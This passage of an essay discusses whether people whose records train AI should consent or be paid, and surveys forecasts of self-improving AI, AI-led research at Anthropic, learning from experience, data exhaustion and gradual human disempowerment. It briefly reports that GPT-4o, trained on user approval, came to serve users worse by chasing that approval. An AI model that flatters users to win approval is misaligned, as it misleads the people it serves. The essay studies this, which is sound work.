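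Paying people individually would be a poor remedy, because each share would be tiny. If a company set aside $2 billion a year for 500 million users, each would get $4. But people could still bargain as a group, as workers with little individual power usually do. The petition at Meta, which asked for an end to the recording rather than for money, was an attempt to do that. Some contributions are also worth far more than the average. A laboratory may need only a few thousand demonstrations of hard reasoning, and it already pays specialists for them.

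Working out who contributed what is also difficult. Farrell and Shalizi say that someone with access to a model and its training text can trace connections from an answer to particular sources. But these connections show influence, which is different from value. A widely copied sentence may have a thousand possible authors, and removing any one of them would change nothing.

Payment might also spoil the data. An edit to a drafted email is useful evidence because the user wants a good email. If a company paid for each edit, some people would make edits for the money, and the log would no longer be reliable evidence of what people wanted. This is a good argument against paying per edit, but it doesn't justify taking the data without asking. A company could instead compensate people with free access (as with WildChat), a share in a collective fund or a say in how it uses the records.

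The labour view fits some cases badly. People who played Go on a public server were enjoying themselves, and it seems strained to call their games work. They may still have had an interest in how the records of those games were used, but that interest is closer to a claim about permission than about wages.

### Sharing without a choice

"Sharing" can mean having something in common, as two people share a language. In that sense, a model trained on human text shares a great deal with the people who wrote it, whether or not anyone gave permission. But the word also suggests a voluntary exchange, and much of the claim's appeal depends on this second meaning. When an employer collects an employee's knowledge through a recorder on her work laptop that she can't switch off, she has not shared it in the second sense.

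Licklider's comparison doesn't settle the matter, because neither the fig tree nor the insect chose the arrangement. They are partners only in that each depends on the other and both benefit. A person can reasonably expect more. She can ask what a company will do with her records, refuse, or want a different deal. An arrangement that ignores this is a poor example of cooperation, even if it leaves her better off.

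Control over the result matters too. A user who corrects a chatbot has no say in whether the company treats her correction as a rule for everyone, or in which later models it uses the correction to train. Her position resembles that of Licklider's operators, who were there more to help than to be helped. If she supplies the judgement and somebody else decides what the machine will learn and who may use it, she is closer to a component of the system than a partner in it.

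Evans and colleagues take the problem of controlling AI seriously. They compare RLHF with a parent correcting a child, and doubt that such correction can keep up with billions of agents. They would rely instead on institutions with defined roles. A court, for example, relies on the roles of judge, attorney and jury, regardless of who fills them. Government and corporate AI systems would audit each other. Their examples are decisions AI systems make about people, such as hiring and sentencing. They don't discuss consent or payment for the people whose records train the systems, although similar institutions could handle both. An elected committee of employees with the power to inspect and stop a recorder would have answered several of the objections at Meta.

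### Learning from people and serving them

Learning from people is not really an alternative to serving them, though the claim also sets the two against each other. A trainee doctor learns from her patients while she treats them, and her later patients benefit. Cursor's Tab served programmers better by learning from their rejections to interrupt them less often.

The two can still conflict. A system that learns from live use has to try things it is unsure about. When Tab tests a doubtful suggestion that turns out to be bad, a programmer is briefly distracted for the sake of later users. Most people would probably accept this from a system that suggests code, but they might not accept it from one that gives medical advice.

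A more serious conflict arises when the signal a model learns from doesn't match the person's interests. GPT-4o learned from users' approval and served them worse as a result. More learning of that kind would not have helped. The developers had to decide that the model should not learn some of what people were teaching it, and they could not make that judgement from the clicks alone.

A system may not serve the people who teach it. A home robot can learn from operators who will never own one, and an office agent can learn from an employee whose job it later takes over. The operators' wages may be fair compensation, but the employee has helped build something useful for someone else, and she is worse off the better it learns.

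## Other forecasts of human-machine change

People who supply training data can ask for more in return if companies will keep needing it, so an employee whose recordings train an agent has little bargaining power if the agent will soon learn without her. Forecasters of human-machine change rarely discuss payment, but most of their forecasts imply a view on whether progress will keep depending on learning from people. Evans and colleagues think it will, because they regard intelligence as social. Others expect machines to advance beyond what people can teach them, and some think nearly everyone is predicting change too soon.

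### Machines that design better machines

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) makes the classic argument that machines will stop needing people. Good, a British statistician, imagined a machine that could far surpass anyone at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

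I. J. Good expected the designers of an ultraintelligent machine to need a better understanding of the human brain or human thought. He didn't foresee that a machine might get much of its ability by copying what people had written. He thought someone would more likely than not build the machine in the twentieth century.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He called its arrival the Singularity because he thought existing ways of predicting the future would fail after that.

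Vinge described another route, which he called intelligence amplification. Computer networks and better interfaces might make people superhumanly intelligent, and he thought this was probably easier than building an intelligent machine from nothing, because human minds already work. He suggested letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments, and designing decision-support systems that take guidance from the user as well as giving it. Intelligence amplification is close to Licklider's partnership, and people remain essential to it, but Vaccaro and colleagues' results for teams of people and computers are discouraging.

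He said that if his forecast was wrong, engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s, and the world would have very powerful computers that never "wake up".

By August 2026 several industry leaders believed that the Singularity had begun. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying "We are now, like, in the singularity". Axios defines the term as the moment when machines begin accelerating their own evolution, a much less demanding definition than Vinge's. It also reports that people still choose the research goals, check the results and oversee the computing.

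### How far AI research runs itself

A better machine may take longer to find the next improvement than the last one took, because the easy improvements tend to come first. Good's argument assumes that it won't. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out how strong the feedback has to be for progress to keep accelerating without more researchers or chips.

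They call algorithmic efficiency $A$. If $A$ doubles, developers need half as much computing to train a model of the same ability. The rate at which researchers improve it is $\dot A$, and the ability of the resulting models is $C$. Progress accelerates by itself if:

$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A} + \varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\;\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

Each $\varepsilon$ is an elasticity, the percentage change in the first quantity when the second rises by 1 per cent. The first term measures how past improvements affect the search for new ones. The product measures the loop Good had in mind, in which better algorithms make more capable models, which then find better algorithms.

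Suppose the first term is 0.4 and the other two are 0.8 and 0.5, so the total is 0.4 + (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.8. Doubling efficiency then multiplies the flow of improvements by 1.74, which is less than double, so the growth rate falls by 13 per cent. If more capable models helped research more, so that the second term were 1.4, the total would be 1.1 and the growth rate would rise by 7 per cent with every doubling.

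For real AI development, Cunningham and colleagues measured ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one scale. They calculate that each extra point must make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. They roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, that would multiply productivity by about 2.4, but self-sustaining acceleration would require a factor of about 4.

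But the estimate has been rising, and it relies partly on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post of 17 September 2026, Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its own research work AI performs. Claude "leads" 26 per cent of this work, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*. "Leads" means that the model completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that there is no standard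 method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks.

The share of the work that Claude leads also does not determine how much faster research goes. If Claude did the 26 per cent of the work that it leads instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would run only about 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be higher, because Claude helps with most of the remaining work too, or lower, because people have to check what it does. The Decoder reports that human code review had already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

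Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, found no sustained doubling of the company's pace of development. In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), the analysis found that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Both findings could be right, because a recent doubling may not have lasted long enough to count as sustained, and some of the speed-up may have come from extra staff and chips. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations.

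A public test has produced less dramatic results. Volunteers have competed to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and 82 successive improvements have made the training 33 times as fast. METR set six AI models to work on an already highly optimised version, with a budget of up to $10,000. The Decoder reports that AI agents had made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to robots that quickly pick the low-hanging fruit, which speeds up the harvest considerably, but only once.

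People contribute to AI research mainly as researchers, and few of the tasks depend on new preference data. A program can measure whether a change makes training faster, and that measurement can serve as a verifiable reward. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow ability to do this research from the broad abilities that other work requires. A laboratory could therefore automate much of its research and still need judgements from lawyers and nurses to make its models useful to them. For now, researchers who can tell which ideas are worth trying have the strongest bargaining position, but they would lose it if models acquired the same judgement.

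### Learning from experience instead of records

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) expect agents to learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton co-wrote a standard textbook on reinforcement learning. They argue that a fixed collection of human data cannot contain theorems nobody has proved, and that an improving agent needs data that improves with it. They also say that progress from imitating people is "demonstrably slowing", but they cite no measurement.

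Their best example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs a computer can check. It started with about 100,000 proofs written by people and then generated about 100 million of its own. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof supports their forecast about where most of the data will come from, but it still started from human work, like DeepSeek-R1-Zero and unlike AlphaGo Zero.

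Silver and Sutton expect people to remain part of the process. They object to rewards based on what they call prejudgement, when an expert rates an action without seeing what it leads to, such as by giving a cake recipe a high mark after only reading it. If someone eats the cake and says that it was dry, they call that a grounded reward, because it reports a consequence. They also count exam results, heart rates and profits as grounded signals.

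They suggest letting the user decide which signals matter. In a simple version, the reward is a weighted sum:

$$r = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2$$

Silver and Sutton think a little human data could guide a great deal of autonomous learning by changing how an agent weighs its measurements. Suppose a fitness agent counts each extra thousand daily steps as one point ($s_1$) and each hour of lost sleep as minus one ($s_2$), with starting weights of 1 and 0. A plan that adds 3,000 steps but takes away an hour of sleep scores 3, and a gentler plan that adds 2,000 steps without reducing sleep scores 2, so the agent recommends the harder plan. When the user reports that she is exhausted, the system raises the weight on sleep to 2. The harder plan now scores 1 and the gentler one still scores 2, so a single complaint has changed what the agent will learn from months of measurements.

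But the system's main goal is now to satisfy the user, and training GPT-4o on user satisfaction went wrong. Silver and Sutton reply that developers can often correct a bad reward gradually as people show concern, though they concede that this is not guaranteed to work. It works best when people notice the harm early enough to undo it.

Real-world experience also takes time. Silver and Sutton point out that a new drug still needs trials, however quickly an AI system designs it. They say this may limit how fast AI can improve itself, a constraint that Good's argument does not include.

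Composer and π∗0.6 have moved in the predicted direction by learning from practice, though both started from human data. The forecast would look wrong if agents stopped improving at open-ended work, such as writing or managing a project, whenever their developers stopped buying new demonstrations and expert ratings.

If Silver and Sutton are right, people's current reactions will become more valuable for training AI, and old text will become less so. Companies cannot get these reactions from an archive, because a user's report of next month's headaches, for example, does not exist yet. Users as a group could therefore have more power than writers do now, because they could stop reporting their reactions. Most would probably keep reporting them, though, to get better advice.

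### When the public text runs out

In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated that there are about 300 trillion tokens of public, human-written text good enough for training, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They projected that developers would be training models on all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if they trained models for longer than is most efficient.

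DeepSeek-V3-Base, released at the end of 2024, used 14.8 trillion tokens, about 5 per cent of the central estimate of the stock, 300 trillion. If the number of tokens per model grew 2.5 times a year, it would reach that estimate after 3.3 years, in 2028. A stock ten times larger would last only about two and a half years longer, so the wide range of estimates gives a fairly narrow range of dates.

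In the 2022 version of the study, the researchers expected high-quality text to run out before 2026. They revised this after finding that carefully filtered web pages work well and that models can usefully train on the same text several times. The period covered by the newer projection has only just begun, and the largest laboratories don't publish how much text they use, so nobody outside them can check it properly.

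Developers have meanwhile turned to reinforcement learning and machine-written text. Cunningham and colleagues list a shortage of good data as a possible bottleneck, but also cite the view that most algorithmic improvements get more out of the same data. Running out of public text may therefore matter less than seemed likely in 2022, even if the predicted date proves accurate. The clearest sign that it does matter would be if base models stopped improving once the supply of new text stopped growing, despite more computing power and more synthetic data.

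A shortage of public text would help people with new data to offer, but not most of those who wrote the existing text, since companies already have copies. Villalobos and colleagues counted only public text, which excludes private messages, recordings of office work and the reactions of Cursor's users. A company that has used up the web's text has a stronger reason to want all of these, so employees could either get a better offer for their data or be recorded with no way to stop it.

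### Joining people to machines

The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects the boundary between human teachers and machines to disappear. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted his version of the Singularity for 2045, and he kept that date in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He predicts human-level AI by 2029. In the 2030s, he expects tiny devices in the brain to connect the neocortex, its outer layer, to remote computers. He expects people connected this way to be about a million times more intelligent by 2045.

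His argument is based on the price of computing, which has fallen steadily for many decades as each generation of technology helped engineers build the next. This trend is good evidence that computing will get cheaper, but much weaker evidence about the future of brain implants, which depend on surgery, clinical trials and knowledge of what the brain's signals mean.

Kurzweil imagines extra computing becoming part of a person's own thinking, so nobody would have to infer what she meant from her clicks. By contrast, a person who shares intelligence through data and tools stays separate from the machine, which can work for other people without her.

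Surgeons have implanted devices that let some paralysed people move a cursor or produce speech. Vinge estimated in 1993 that even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients, and that a connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second. But restoring a lost ability is much easier than adding a new one, and nobody has extended a healthy person's reasoning with an implant. Kurzweil's forecast would fail if nobody had done so by the end of the 2030s. It would also matter much less if machines became so capable that a connected human brain added nothing, as an amateur now adds nothing to a Go program.

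A person who merged with a machine would still depend on whoever ran the computers at the other end, so the question of payment might remain even though she would be both the teacher and the one who benefits. She could hardly leave part of her mind at the office as an employee leaves a work laptop, so before the operation she would need to settle who may record the signals. Vinge worried about a different imbalance, that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite".

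### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think all of this will take much longer. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which brought widespread change over several decades. They distinguish between inventing new methods, developing products, and changing how organisations work, which is slow. For example, factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and production around them.

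Narayanan and Kapoor expect delay partly because much of what a job requires is tacit, so a machine cannot learn it from documents. It would have to learn in the workplace, where mistakes affect people and managers have good reasons to limit experiments. They also expect more and more human work to consist of directing and checking AI, which would leave a long record of corrections for machines to learn from.

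Rapid progress at Anthropic doesn't refute forecasts of slow change, because they mainly concern what happens outside the laboratory. Axios similarly expects that even a very fast acceleration inside the laboratory could take far longer to change daily life. But a short training cycle weakens part of the case for slow change. Cursor released improved versions of its agent every five hours, and its users didn't have to reorganise anything to benefit. Programming may be unusual, since mistakes are often easy to undo and the work already happens on a computer. An agent that did important work reliably from its first week at an unfamiliar hospital or law firm, without learning from the staff, would be stronger evidence against these forecasts.

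People who supply data have their best bargaining position under this forecast. If machines need decades of instruction from experienced staff, the staff have time to organise and can threaten to withhold that instruction. They can also ask for rules before the recording starts. Meta's employees had neither the time nor the choice, but a company that needs corrections from its staff for years has more reason to keep them willing.

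### When institutions need people less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) warns that people could lose control without any machine seizing it. It argues that companies, governments and culture serve human interests partly because they depend on human workers, taxpayers, customers and citizens, and that this dependence weakens as machines replace what people contribute. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated, as is already the case for some governments that rely on oil revenue.

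People could lose power to AI without anyone making a malicious decision. A firm that keeps slower human managers loses business to one that doesn't, and a ministry that ignores an AI adviser may make worse decisions. These losses also reinforce one another, because people with less economic power find it harder to defend their political power.

One objection is that people already protect many who contribute little labour, such as children and the very old, and voters could likewise decide that everyone should share in what machines produce. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that those protections arose in societies whose governments needed the children's parents and the old people's working sons and daughters. It is uncertain whether such laws would last long after that need had gone, and no historical example settles the question. The evidence for the forecast so far is mostly analogies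 and early signs, such as Meta's plan for agents to do most of the work. The forecast would look much weaker if people kept their incomes and political influence in places where machines had done most of the work for many years.

Data may offer people some protection while machines still learn from them, but less than labour does. A strike stops production the next day, but a company whose employees refuse to be recorded still has last year's recordings and the skills its models have already learned. People who want lasting influence would therefore have to use the period in which companies need their data to obtain something that outlasts that need, such as legal rights or a share of ownership.

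| Forecast | Role of human data | Deciding observation |
|---|---|---|
| Machines improve themselves | Large at first, then small | Whether research keeps accelerating with no more staff, chips or human data |
| Machines amplify human intelligence | People remain part of the system | Whether people with AI regularly outperform the better of the two alone |
| Agents learn from experience | Small but continuing: goals, complaints and reported results | Whether agents keep improving at open-ended work without new demonstrations or expert ratings |
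| Public text runs out | Old text adds little more; new and private records gain value | Whether base models stop improving when the supply of new text stops growing |
| People merge with machines | Signals pass directly between brain and computer | Whether implants extend healthy people's reasoning by the end of the 2030s |
| Organisations adopt AI slowly | Staff teach machines tacit knowledge for decades | Whether agents do important work in unfamiliar organisations without learning from staff |
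| People lose influence | One more contribution that institutions may stop needing | Whether people keep income and political power where machines do most of the work |
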